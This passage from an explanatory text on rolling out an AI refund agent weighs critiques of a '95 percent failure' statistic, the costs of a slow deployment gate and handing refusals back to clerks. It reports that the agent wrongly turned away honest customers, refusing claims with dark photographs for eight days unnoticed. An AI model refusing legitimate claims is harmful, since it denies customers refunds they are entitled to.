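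Robert Wiblin, a critic of the 95 percent claim, points out that 80 percent of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of every 100 companies, about 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, a quarter of those that tried. The 95 percent failure figure includes companies that never ran a pilot. Wiblin calls the claim "100% wrong", which is slightly overstated, since three-quarters of the companies that tried had not reported success within six months.

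BigDATAwire adds that the report hardly explains how it calculated the figure, and that it counts pilots as failures if they brought some benefit but no sustained profit. The refund pilot would fail by that standard however well it went, because at 200 claims a day it saves 600 euros, while checking every case and paying an engineer costs 700.

Costa (2026) nevertheless cites the claim as independent evidence in *The Deployment Wall*. He also offers a model of six stages at which AI projects drop out, which he says reproduces the low survival rate. But he acknowledges that the model's dropout rates are illustrative, and changing them can produce almost any survival rate, so the model doesn't confirm the claim. If each stage stops 40 percent of the projects that reach it, about 5 percent survive all six, but if each stops 20 percent, about 26 percent do.

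The research firm Gartner forecasts that 40 percent of agent projects will be cancelled, but a forecast doesn't show how many have failed. A cancellation also isn't always a failure. If the retailer stops a project at the gate because the agent refuses too many honest customers, the gate has worked, but the project still counts as cancelled.

### Giving work back to people

A company can withdraw only part of an agent's authority. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, handed customer service work to an AI assistant and later went partly back to human staff. The retailer could let the agent keep paying claims while employees decide every refusal. With about 200 refusals a day at six minutes each, this would take 20 hours and cost 600 euros a day, a tenth of what the agent saves. It would also address the agent's most harmful mistake, turning away honest customers.

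Handing even part of the work back to staff requires people who still know how to do it. IMDA warns that when agents take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from, employees may lose the basic skills they need to run a process by hand when the agent fails. A year after the gate, the retailer may have no clerk with experience of checking product photographs.

The retailer's 25 refund clerks could each spend one day a month deciding claims without the agent. This would give up 200 hours of savings a month, or one day's worth. The retailer also shouldn't permanently reassign the clerks in the first weeks at full volume, when it is most likely to need them back.

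### What a slow gate costs

Each day that the agent handles 200 claims instead of 2,000, employees spend 180 hours, worth 5,400 euros, on the rest. Collecting evidence for fifteen days therefore costs up to 81,000 euros in staff time, and the four days of gradual increase cost another 15,000. A runaway day would cost 54,000 euros in overpayments. On these figures, a manager who wants to skip the gate has a stronger case than cautious colleagues may admit. Costa goes further, arguing that waiting is the most expensive option because companies that learn to deploy AI now gain an advantage that latecomers can't easily buy. He works for a technology services company and doesn't measure this advantage.

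The 96,000 euros is a maximum, though. If the retailer can use only half of the freed hours, it forgoes 48,000. The comparison also leaves out the customers whom a faulty agent would wrongly refuse, and there would be ten times as many of them each day at full volume. It also assumes that the fault lasts one day, but the retailer's agent refused claims with dark photographs for eight days before anyone noticed.

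Dixon's simulations give a rough idea of when caution is worthwhile. In his model, caution reduced annual growth by 2.8 percentage points when the AI was perfect and saved 8.1 points when it was fragile. If those were the only two possibilities, caution would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fragile AI was above about one in four. Dixon simulated markets, not refunds, but a manager who has never seen a particular agent handle real customers would be bold to assume a much lower chance.

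The retailer can also shorten the gate by giving the agent more claims each day. At 600 claims a day, the agent would reach the required 3,000 cases in five days instead of 15. Checking them would still take 100 hours, and the retailer would forgo 21,000 euros instead of 81,000. But the retailer would have less time to hear complaints or see what fraudsters try, so the checks in the first month at full volume would be more important.

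Much of the delay in a large company comes after the evidence is complete. If the decision waits for a monthly committee meeting, the average wait is about 15 days, which costs another 81,000 euros, and the retailer learns very little in that time. So the owner and the reviewer have two working days to decide at the gate.
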